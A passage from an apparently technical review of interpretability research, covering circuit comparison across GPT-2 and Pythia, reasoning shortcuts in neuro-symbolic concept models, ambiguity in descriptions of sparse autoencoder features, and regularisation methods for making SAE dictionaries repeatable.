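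Earlier studies of indirect object identification had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Scores within each family were high even between models of different sizes, so researchers might be able to interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to the much larger Pythia-2.8B.

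The test can also compare tasks. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general, and significantly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence. That fits their expectation that these predictions depend mostly on grammar.

They support the test with two bounds. The lower bound is

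ε ≥ (d − s) / (L + 1),

where d is the difference between the two models' representations and s allows for differences in their outputs and for imperfect representations. L measures how much a small change in a circuit can alter its representation. Very different representations therefore rule out closely equivalent interpretations, unless s or L is large.

The converse, that similar representations imply similar interpretations, is less certain. The upper bound on the distance between two interpretations depends on both d and how widely the implementations of each interpretation are spread. Sun and Toneva point out that, by Sutter and colleagues' result, this spread can reach its maximum if any alignment is allowed. Similar representations are then little evidence that the interpretations match. Sun and Toneva's definition is useful only once researchers have decided which alignments to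 allow and how detailed an interpretation should be.

The test on language models also depended on circuits that other researchers had already found, because the variants were made by changing components outside those circuits. In the hand-built XOR network, someone who started from {h₁, h₂} would create variants by changing h₃ and h₄, while someone who started from {h₃, h₄} would change h₁ and h₂. The two would test the same network against different sets of implementations.

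## Can one concept have several definitions that fit the same labels?

In the tests on circuits, analysts choose and name the variables after training, but other models have named variables built in. A concept bottleneck model first turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone, usually with a linear layer. A neuro-symbolic model also predicts from concepts, but with logical rules, which researchers often write in advance. For example, a driving model might detect "red light" and "pedestrian" and apply the rule that the car must stop for either.

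Labelling concepts is expensive, so researchers often train these models on the final labels only. Several definitions of each concept may then fit those labels. The driving model could mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop whenever it should. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. The model fits the labels as well as possible, but its concepts don't have their intended meaning. This becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. For example, an ambulance that used them with an extra rule letting it pass red lights in an emergency might drive at pedestrians.

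### One detector, two tasks

Suppose that each input is a pair of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. One detector reads both images, and the label is the XOR of its two readings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of reasoning shortcuts, use this example. Now negate the detector, so that it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True digits | Negated readings | XOR: true / negated | AND: true / negated |
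|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Both detectors give the same XOR labels. The table covers every possible pair, so more data can't distinguish the detectors. If the model must also predict the AND of the digits, the negated detector fails on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). But if the training data contain only unequal pairs, the negated detector still gets both the XOR and AND labels right.

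A negated concept detector gives the wrong answer on every image, because the concept was named before training started. Negation was harmless for a feature direction in an SAE because nobody had decided in advance what its sign should mean.

### Counting the shortcuts

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues shows how to count the shortcuts that a task allows. Let α be a map from each true combination of concepts g to the combination that the model reports, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label. The map fits the training data if

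β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

One of the fitting maps is the correct one, and all the others are shortcuts. If the data contain every combination and the model can learn any map, the number of fitting maps is

the product, over all labels y, of n_y to the power n_y,

where n_y is the number of combinations with label y. Each of these combinations can go to any of the n_y combinations that have the same label.

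With three bits and their XOR as the label, each label has four combinations. The paper's formulas then give these counts:

| Condition | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| The AND of the three bits as a second label | 4⁴ × 3³ × 1 = 6,912 |
| Reconstruction: different combinations must stay different | 4! × 4! = 576 |
| Concept labels for two combinations from each class | 4² × 4² = 256 |
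| The same concept labels, with reconstruction | 2! × 2! = 4 |
| One detector shared by all three bits | 1 |

Reconstruction means training the model to rebuild the input from its concepts, which it can't do if it merges two different combinations of concept values. The shared detector is the most effective remedy here because it leaves so few maps to choose from. Even negating every bit doesn't fit the labels, because flipping three bits changes their XOR, unlike flipping two.

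For larger tasks, it is hard even to tell whether a shortcut exists. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped is not enough, because rotating three or more may still satisfy all the rules.

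They also study how many concept labels are needed to identify the correct definition. In their opening example, four outputs must each take a different value from 0 to 3. The first and last must sum to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy this. Fixing the second output at 1 leaves two of them, and a second label, on the first or last output, leaves only the correct one. They report that the first label leaves four assignments, which is true only if outputs may share a value. In favourable cases like this, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of assignments.

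### What the remedies achieved

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog applies the rules to the probabilities of the concepts, while the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network for breaking the rules. On the three-bit XOR task and on adding two handwritten digits, the researchers kept 30 training runs per system, all of which fitted the labels almost perfectly. Although the data contained every combination, between 83 and 100 per cent of these runs had learned a shortcut, compared with none when the systems used a shared detector.

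A shared detector was not enough when the data left out most combinations. In another addition task, the training data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed even and odd digits. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, in either order. A detector can read 0, 2 and 4 as one higher and 6 and 8 as one lower, and every sum stays right. Shifts of 0 to 5 keep all the readings between 0 and 9. The odd digits also allow six shifts, so 6 × 6 = 36 detectors fit. (The paper reports 7 × 7 = 49, but its own equations have only 36 solutions.)

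Requiring all ten digits to have different readings would leave two detectors, the correct one and one that swaps the even and odd digits. Concept labels for 4 and 9 would leave only the correct one, because each label determines the shift for its half of the digits. In practice, neither remedy worked well alone. The table gives F1 scores for labels and then for concepts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model finds most true cases and produces few false positives.

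| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The entropy penalty encourages the model to use all ten digits equally often. Concept labels alone failed because training did not find the correct detector, which is the only one that satisfies both the sums and the labels. DeepProbLog, for instance, settled on a worse solution that misread even the labelled digits. The semantic loss kept its high label scores, probably because it predicts labels with an extra neural layer that can compensate for wrong concepts.

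Training on an extra task worked much better. With only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), a detector can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 without changing any sum. Adding multiplication rules this out, because the product of the last pair would be 0 instead of 3. Concept scores were about 0 for models that learned only addition, 38 to 78 for models that learned only multiplication, and above 98 for models that learned both. This method requires a second label for every example, and someone has to find a second task that separates the concepts.

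The problem is harder with real images, such as those in BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. If the model can learn any map, the paper's formula gives about 10⁹⁰³ maps that fit the rules. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of these labels were poor, and the model still failed to separate the concepts needed for left turns. Reconstruction is impractical here because the model would have to separate a pedestrian from the background before rebuilding either, according to the overview.

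Even if no practical remedy removes every shortcut, researchers can find out which concepts are affected. The bears method trains five to ten concept extractors to fit the labels while disagreeing with one another about the concepts. In the driving example, they would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. Averaging their predictions then gives low confidence only where the labels don't determine the concept. Researchers can focus their concept labeling on those cases.

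### When the model also learns the rules

If a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, the AND task no longer excludes the negated detector, because the model can pair it with the rule "neither reading is 1" and get every label right. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) count this pair as correct, because renaming the readings restores both the intended concept and the intended rule. They use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" only for solutions that reordering or renaming values cannot fix.

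Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. A model could reduce each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and learn to subtract the second parity from the first. This gives the right label for every training pair if the data never put an even digit before an odd one. On an unseen pair such as (2, 3), it gives −1 instead of 1. In a version with only small digits, they report 64 shortcuts when the rule for combining the digits is fixed and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when the model learns it.

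They also prove that if a task has no joint shortcuts among models that always give definite answers, every model that fits the labels best has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming. The proof assumes that a model can't become more confident in a label by splitting its probability between concepts. The experiments fit this theory. On adding two digits, which has no joint shortcuts, five types of model that learned their own rules had concept scores of 80 to 99. On predicting the parity of the sum, their concept scores were only 7 to 49, although their label scores were at least 90.

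To see which kind of help matters, the researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on parity data without the even–odd pairs, then tested it on those pairs:

| Extra training signal | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Labels for the true digits fed to the rule layer | 99 | 1 |
| Concept labels | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

Concept labels alone were not enough, because a model can recognise every digit and still learn the wrong rule. Even with both signals, the rule layer scored only 69 on unseen pairs when given the true digits. On unbiased parity data, reconstruction and the entropy penalty did not improve the concepts. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, stopped the model from merging digits but did not make it identify them correctly.

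### Two descriptions of one feature

With SAE features the order is reversed, and the description comes after the feature. A language model usually writes the description from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The description is then scored, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Scores can be very low. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that in the first large study of this kind, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. They add that the descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes them.

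Different descriptions of a feature can also get the same high score. Suppose a feature is active on "green", and all the test examples come from articles about political parties. "The word green" and "the word green in politics" then score the same. To find out which is right, we need to test the feature on a new input where they differ, such as "green apple".

When two descriptions score differently, which one ranks higher can depend on the test. Suppose the feature is active on the word "green" in political contexts, which make up half of its uses. One description is "the word green", and the other is "green in the names of German parties", which covers 60 per cent of the active cases. If a model writes new examples from each description, half of those from the first activate the feature, while all of those from the second do. If the model instead uses each description to sort known active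 examples from random text, the first catches all the active examples and makes almost no errors, because random text rarely contains "green". The second misses 40 per cent of the active examples. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also notes that tests that generate examples penalise broad descriptions, while tests that recognise examples penalise narrow ones.

### More exact definitions

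Boggust and colleagues describe features in a small formal language instead of free text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches every form of a word, and a "field" matches a category. For example, the symbol for "color" would match only "color", the lexeme would also match "colors" and "coloring", and the field would also match "red" and "blue". Other parts restrict a pattern to a context or join patterns. The researchers chose these parts by examining thousands of features until they found none that the language could not describe.

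They tested it on 100 features per layer from SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. The writer must choose between one word, its variants and a whole category, which free text often leaves vague. But the evidence may not favor one of these over the others. If all ten examples shown to the model contain "color", the symbol and the lexeme fit equally well. The method also assumes that a category such as "color" has clear limits, but the model that applies the description still has to decide whether "blonde" belongs.

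Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a definition of concepts instead. They treat a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as past or present tense, that helped to produce the text. For a text x, they show that the activations h are approximately

h ≈ A × (the logarithms of the probabilities of every concept value, given x) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. A feature should therefore measure how probable a concept value is given the text, whereas an SAE has no such target. The result assumes that the model predicts the next token optimally and that its output vectors for different tokens are varied enough. The text must also almost determine the concepts, and the probabilities of the concepts must change little from one next token to another.

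Recovering the probabilities from h is again ambiguous, because many combinations can produce the same activations. Liu and colleagues therefore favor solutions in which few concept values are probable at once. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may still fit equally well, and that some may capture noise. Their method did better than SAEs in a comparison across 113 data sets, which is evidence that its features are useful but not that they are unique.

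The theorem also takes the list of concepts as given. Suppose the hidden variables are "past tense" and "plural", each 0 or 1, and we replace "plural" with the XOR of the two. The new pair carries the same information, and the theorem's conditions depend only on the full combination of values, so they hold for both lists. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the first list, though most people would find it more natural.

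## What can regularisation settle, and what does it cost?

Liu and colleagues' preference for sparse solutions is an example of regularisation, which means adding a penalty or constraint to a fitting problem to choose among equally good solutions. Penalties are easy to add and can make training much more repeatable, but a repeatable result can still be wrong if the penalty's assumption isn't true of the model.

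### Two thermometers and three penalties

For two thermometers that always agree, the data fix only the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The lasso adds the penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). This costs 2λ for every split into non-negative weights, so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) still tie, although (5, −3) is now worse because it costs 8λ. Ridge regression adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) instead, which costs 4λ at (2, 0) but only 2λ at (1, 1), the lowest value on the line. The elastic net adds both penalties, and its squared part is enough to select equal weights. (All three also pull the sum slightly below 2. With λ = 0.1 and readings of variance 1, the lasso gives a sum of 1.95.)

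The lasso is useful because it can remove inputs. Its absolute-value penalty falls by the same amount for each unit a weight shrinks, however small the weight already is, so an input that barely reduces the error gets a weight of exactly zero. With the squared penalty, the reduction gets smaller as the weight shrinks, so weak inputs usually keep small weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the standard interpretation of the two penalties as prior beliefs about the weights. The absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which favours sparse weights, and the squared penalty to a normal distribution, which favours small and evenly spread ones.

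The lasso can be unstable when two inputs are nearly identical. If the second thermometer has a small error with variance 0.01, the lasso with λ = 0.1 gives the weights (1.95, 0). If the first thermometer has the error instead, the weights become (0, 1.95), so a difference that hardly affects prediction reverses the explanation. Ridge is much more stable, with weights of about (1.00, 0.91) in the first case and (0.91, 1.00) in the second, but it keeps both inputs when one would be enough.

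The choice of units can decide how the lasso divides the weight. Suppose someone records the second of two identical thermometers in half-degrees, so its numbers are twice as large. The fit now requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and the lasso puts all the weight on the second thermometer, because a weight of 1 there has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the first. Analysts usually rescale the inputs to prevent this, but the rescaling is also a convention.

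A penalty finds the right point on the line only if its assumption is true of the process that produced the target. Ridge gives identical readings equal weights, which is right if the target is the sum of the two readings. If the target is twice the first reading, ridge gives the same wrong answer on every run. The lasso's assumption that one input is enough would then be correct, but the lasso could not identify which input because the readings are identical.

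### Penalties on codes and weights

The classic SAE puts a lasso penalty on its code, and TopK SAEs omit it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the effect of adding this penalty back to a TopK SAE. Suppose an activation has length 3 and lies along the direction in which the activations vary most. One feature in that direction reconstructs it exactly with a coefficient of 3. Two features, one 60 degrees to each side, also reconstruct it exactly, with a coefficient of 3 each. Both codes can fit within the TopK limit, but the penalty is 3 for the first and 6 for the second.

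In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 without the penalty, 93.6 per cent of the 50 most important features were only partly aligned with the main direction. The strongest penalty tested lowered this to 73 per cent. It also made what remained of these features after removing the main direction more alike across seeds. This kind of tie may be one reason classic SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs in some of the earlier comparisons.

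Jedryszek and Crook penalise the SAE's weights rather than its codes, by adding the squared size of the encoder and decoder matrices to the loss. Because they also hold every decoder column at length 1, the penalty in practice acts only on the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's output, worked in 13.0 per cent of trials, compared with 6.3 per cent without the penalty.

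However, the penalty also eliminated about 90 per cent of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 when 40 were active at a time. The number of shared features rose from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699), so most of the improvement in the percentage came from removing features that did not match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but they did not train one. Their unpenalised SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10 per cent of the features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues, using the same model with a smaller dictionary and different settings, found matches in both other runs for 64 per cent.

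*Aligned Training* (2026) ties the encoder to the decoder more directly, by requiring the dot product of each encoder row with its own decoder column to equal 1. If an activation consists of one unit of a feature, that feature's encoder row then gives a value of 1, apart from any offset. Without this constraint, the two directions can rotate away from each other during training. Adding it significantly improved agreement across seeds for both classic and TopK SAEs.

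### Features made from real activations

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the researchers first group them into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each feature move a small distance away from its average. The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 features for DINOv2, an image model.

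| | Classic SAE | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 83.9% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Average similarity between runs | 0.710 | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Coherence | 0.838 | 0.728 | 0.973 |
| Stable rank | 86.8 | 141.6 | 5.9 |

The relaxed version is almost as accurate as TopK and far more stable, but the last two rows complicate the comparison. Stable rank, a rough count of the directions that dominate a dictionary, fell from 142 to 6. When features crowd around a few directions, each is more likely to have a close match in another run. Comparing the 0.927 with the similarity of dictionaries made from random averages of activations would show how much of it is due to crowding. High coherence also makes the codes more ambiguous, because an SAE can swap two nearly parallel features with little loss of accuracy.

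Some of the stability may also come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each feature begins as one of the cluster centres. Runs that share a set of centres therefore begin with the same dictionary, just as the hundred gradient-descent runs all started from (0, 0). To isolate the effect of the constraint, one could repeat the clustering with a new seed for every run, or start an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres.

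The constraint is also appropriate only if every feature resembles some average of activations, which may not be true when a concept never occurs on its own. In the earlier example, an ordinary dog was (1, 0), a labrador was (1, 1), and the direction (0, 1) stood for what distinguishes labradors from other dogs. Every average of dogs and labradors has a first coordinate of 1, so (0, 1) lies outside their convex hull. An archetypal SAE without the relaxation would consistently learn "dog" and "labrador" as separate features, even if the network represented the labrador as a dog with something added.

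The constraint helped in tests with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether some feature detected each kind of object. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed version and 0.81 for TopK. They also compared the features with the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. The benefit in this test depended on the size of the dictionary and how far features could move. For the classifier ConvNeXt, TopK scored 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 features, while the loosest version scored 0.12 with 512 and 0.56 with 32,000.

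### Ordered features and frequency groups

Wang and colleagues use a loss that puts features in a fixed order. During training, they measure the reconstruction error using only the first ℓ features and average it over many values of ℓ. Earlier features therefore have to be useful without the later ones. In an ordinary linear autoencoder with perpendicular features, this loss determines the individual axes of principal component analysis, whereas the usual loss determines only the space they span.

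For overcomplete dictionaries, Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. The theorem assumes a spark large enough to make the dictionary unique up to order and scale, so the new loss determines only the order, and ambiguity in the order is usually harmless. The order also need not follow frequency, because the loss depends on how much error each feature removes. A feature with a coefficient of 10 on 1 per cent of inputs removes more squared error than one with a coefficient of 1 on half of them, so it would come first. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as features of similar strength.

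On artificial data with 100 features of equal strength, the ordered SAE reached a similarity of 0.81 to the true dictionary, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. Agreement between runs rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. In a second artificial test, based on Song and colleagues' design, the order improved but consistency did not clearly improve. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which use a few nested groups of features instead of a complete order. The early features were more stable in the ordered SAE, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of its 4,096 features. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAE was less stable, and its reconstruction was slightly worse.

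Chen and colleagues control how often features are active with a method called Group Bias Adaptation, which divides the features into equal groups and gives each group a target frequency. For example, the target might be 10 per cent for the first group, 5 per cent for the second, and half the previous target for each later group. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm measures how often each feature has been active. It lowers the offset of any feature that exceeds its target, so that the feature needs a stronger input to become active, and raises the offset of any feature that is almost never active. The rest of the training only has to reduce the reconstruction error, without a sparsity penalty.

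The targets mainly act as upper limits, so a feature in the first group may still be rare. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers the true features if the data come from their statistical model, in which activations are sparse sums with non-negative coefficients. In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, the full method matched TopK's balance of sparsity and accuracy and learned more consistent features. Chen and colleagues also rate the classic SAE as consistent and TopK as inconsistent, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose but contradicts Song and colleagues.

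### Training SAEs to agree

A penalty can also act on disagreement itself. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs in parallel and add

α × the average, over all pairs of SAEs, of (1 − their mean maximum cosine similarity).

They also restart an SAE with new weights if too many of its features are inactive early in training. The idea is based on an experiment with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. Features that were similar in two separately trained SAEs also tended to be similar to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 15 features in each SAE closely matched features in the other but no true feature. These false features were rarely active, and they disappeared when the researchers used the full method.

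On GPT-2, the method reduced the reconstruction loss by up to 21 per cent. Those SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, so the method may have sped up training without improving the final result. Agreement between SAEs trained together is not independent evidence. If we trained two thermometer models with a penalty on the difference between their weights, they could agree on (2, 0), (1, 1) or (5, −3), and the penalty would be zero each time. A better test would be to train two separate groups of SAEs and compare a member of one group with a member of the other.

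Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different axes for the same region of the activation space. All these methods have the same limit for such features. A constraint could make every run produce the same axes for the circle of weekdays. This would make results easier to compare, but it would not mean that the network uses those axes.

### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues designed their identifiable SAE around the conditions under which sparse codes are unique. It differs from the ordinary TopK SAE in three ways.

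With signed activations, the encoder keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whether they are positive or negative. One feature can then represent both a direction and its opposite. This leaves room in the dictionary for other features and avoids having two opposite features, which would have the highest possible coherence.

**A conditioning penalty.** Let S be a set of features and G the table of all dot products between them. The penalty is

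tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where tr(G²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries in G, and |S| is the number of features. For two features of length 1 with overlap c, this is c². It is 0 for the perpendicular features a₁ and a₂ from the earlier example, and 0.5 for a₁ and a₃. Reducing it moves the dictionary towards the restricted isometry property, but only on the sets that the data produce. For each activation, S contains the 2k features with the largest raw coefficients, because the encoder is most likely to confuse those.

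An ordinary encoder calculates each raw coefficient separately. If it compares the activation with each feature, it gives a₃ a coefficient of 0.71 for the activation a₁, although a₁ alone is enough. A multistep encoder makes five passes, each using the previous code and a learned matrix to correct for overlaps between features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are small and their features overlap little on the combinations that occur. The features must also appear in varied enough combinations and with varied enough strengths. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When the researchers translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They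 replaced it with a stronger one, under which the theorem holds.

The results on Pythia-160M were mixed. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Code overlap is the Jaccard index of the features active in two runs. These features are chosen either by the SAE's own encoder or by a step-by-step search through the finished dictionary.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Conditioning penalty | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, search |
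|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Signed activations | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| With the penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| With the multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

Signed activations produced most of the gain in stability but reduced accuracy somewhat. The penalty then made the codes more repeatable only when the search algorithm chose them. With the SAE's own encoder, the overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. The multistep encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes. On DINOv2, the penalty also made the codes from the SAE's own encoder more repeatable, and the four overlaps were 0.519, 0.524, 0.585 and 0.356.

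The penalty may have little overlap between features left to remove. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions have an expected penalty of 79/768, or about 0.103, and the penalised SAE is already at 0.114. Its codes still differ considerably between runs, so overlap is probably not the main obstacle. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The theorem cannot establish the cause, because it guarantees close agreement only when the reconstruction error is close to zero. It also depends on the worst combination of features, while the penalty measures an average.

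On artificial data with randomly chosen features, the full method worked almost perfectly, with a dictionary similarity of 0.999 and a code overlap of 0.997. The data suited the method well because the true codes had both positive and negative coefficients, which an ordinary TopK SAE of the same size could not represent. Allowing negative coefficients, with no other change, raised dictionary similarity from 0.61 to 0.94. If a network's features are never negative, the same change adds a freedom that the network doesn't have.

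The most repeatable codes were not the most useful ones. Nelson and colleagues ran four standard tests on the Pythia SAEs:

| SAE | Language model's loss (lower is better) | Finding known concepts | Removing spurious correlations | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Signed activations | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| With the penalty | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
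| With the multistep encoder | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The SAE with signed activations alone had the highest code overlap but the worst score on three of the four tests, although some of the differences are tiny. TopK was clearly best at removing spurious correlations. That test sets features to zero, which may suit SAEs in which zero means a concept is absent. The penalty recovered some of what the signed activations lost on the last two tests. Training the full version took only about an hour longer, five hours instead of four.

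### Regularising the model itself

Penalties on an SAE leave the network unchanged, but Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues for changing the network itself. Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, and a complicated invertible transformation could make a network's internal representation unintelligible without affecting those outputs. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, have a similar problem, and training for smoothness makes them less arbitrary. For the two thermometers, the smoothest model is the ridge solution, (1, 1). Srinivas proposes regularising internal features in the same spirit, but considers the choice of regularisers an open question.

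Removing an exact symmetry does not always make the solution unique. The neurons in a layer are normally interchangeable, so each run can assign features to them in a different order. Permanently fixing some of each neuron's incoming weights can prevent this. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that near-equivalent solutions can remain even then, because the inputs to a layer often vary in only a few directions. A neuron cut off from one pixel may still get the same information from correlated pixels, just as a neuron cut off from the first thermometer could use the second.

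But such a workaround may need larger weights. Training that favours small weights can therefore lead to a consistent assignment of features to neurons, even when every neuron could compute every feature. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that symmetry breaking is a matter of degree and depends on the data as well as the architecture.

Weight-sparse training restricts the network much more severely. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Gao and colleagues' version keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and sets the rest to zero. The limit tightens gradually, until fewer than 1 per cent of the weights remain in some models. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. By replacing activations with their averages, Gao and colleagues confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for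 their tasks.

A small circuit may not be the only one, as the hand-built XOR network showed. Weight sparsity also makes the network less capable. A larger sparse network can recover some of the lost performance while keeping its circuits small. However, training sparse networks takes much more computing power than usual, and it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

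Local constraints can also have unintended effects. An earlier design, SoLU, made the neurons in a layer compete so that a few would dominate. This produced more neurons with a single meaning, but the network also packed many features into the weakly active neurons, and a later normalisation step amplified those features again.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, start from a finished language model instead. They insert an SAE with 65,536 features halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information has to pass through it, and proceed in two steps:

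1. They train the SAE with a penalty on the squared dot products between its features, which pushes the features towards right angles.
2. They freeze the feature directions and fine-tune the language model around them.

Reducing the overlap between features is meant to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others. If two features have an overlap of 0.71, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.71 to the second, as measured by a simple dot product. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output, and this limit falls as the average squared overlap falls. In one demonstration, they took a word problem and replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the right answer, 624.

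Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. This comparison does not show how the whole procedure affects accuracy, because the model with no penalty also had an SAE inserted in the middle and the same kind of fine-tuning. All the fine-tuning used mathematical problems, so the effect on other abilities is unclear.

Barez and colleagues say that this approach gives activations a unique feature representation, but the published experiments don't fully support this. With 20 active features, the coherence condition requires every overlap between features to be below 1/39. The penalty generally lowers the overlaps but doesn't guarantee that all of them meet this limit. Miller and colleagues' main experiments tested interventions, not whether training with another seed would produce the same features.

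### Is it still the same model?

An explanation of a retrained model may not apply to the original. Suppose a company uses the thermometer model with weights (5, −3), and an auditor retrains it with a ridge penalty to get (1, 1). Both models make the same predictions as long as the thermometers agree. But if the true temperature is 10 and the second thermometer breaks and shows 0, the retrained model predicts 10 and the original predicts 50. Even a perfect explanation of the retrained model would not reveal how the original behaves when the thermometers disagree.

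If the company switches to the retrained model, the explanation describes the model in use, and the remaining question is how much worse that model performs. This is the strongest case for regularising a model, because the constraint is then part of how the model in use works. A ridge-trained model relies equally on both thermometers, whatever produced the target.

If the company keeps the original model, the auditor needs separate evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way. Interventions on both models or Sun and Toneva's Congruity score would be more informative than equal accuracy. The same caution applies to fine-tuning around an SAE, which changes the network to suit the dictionary, so a feature that works cleanly in the new network may have no equivalent in the old one.

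## What do controlled changes to the data reveal?

Regularisation chooses among tied explanations without adding evidence about which one is right. Researchers can also change the data and check whether the explanation changes. Resampling draws new records or prompts from the same source to test whether a result was an accident of the sample. Rewording changes the form of the inputs but keeps their meaning, to test whether the result holds for other wordings. Separation changes one of two factors that normally occur together and holds the other fixed, to show which one matters.

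### Breaking an exact tie

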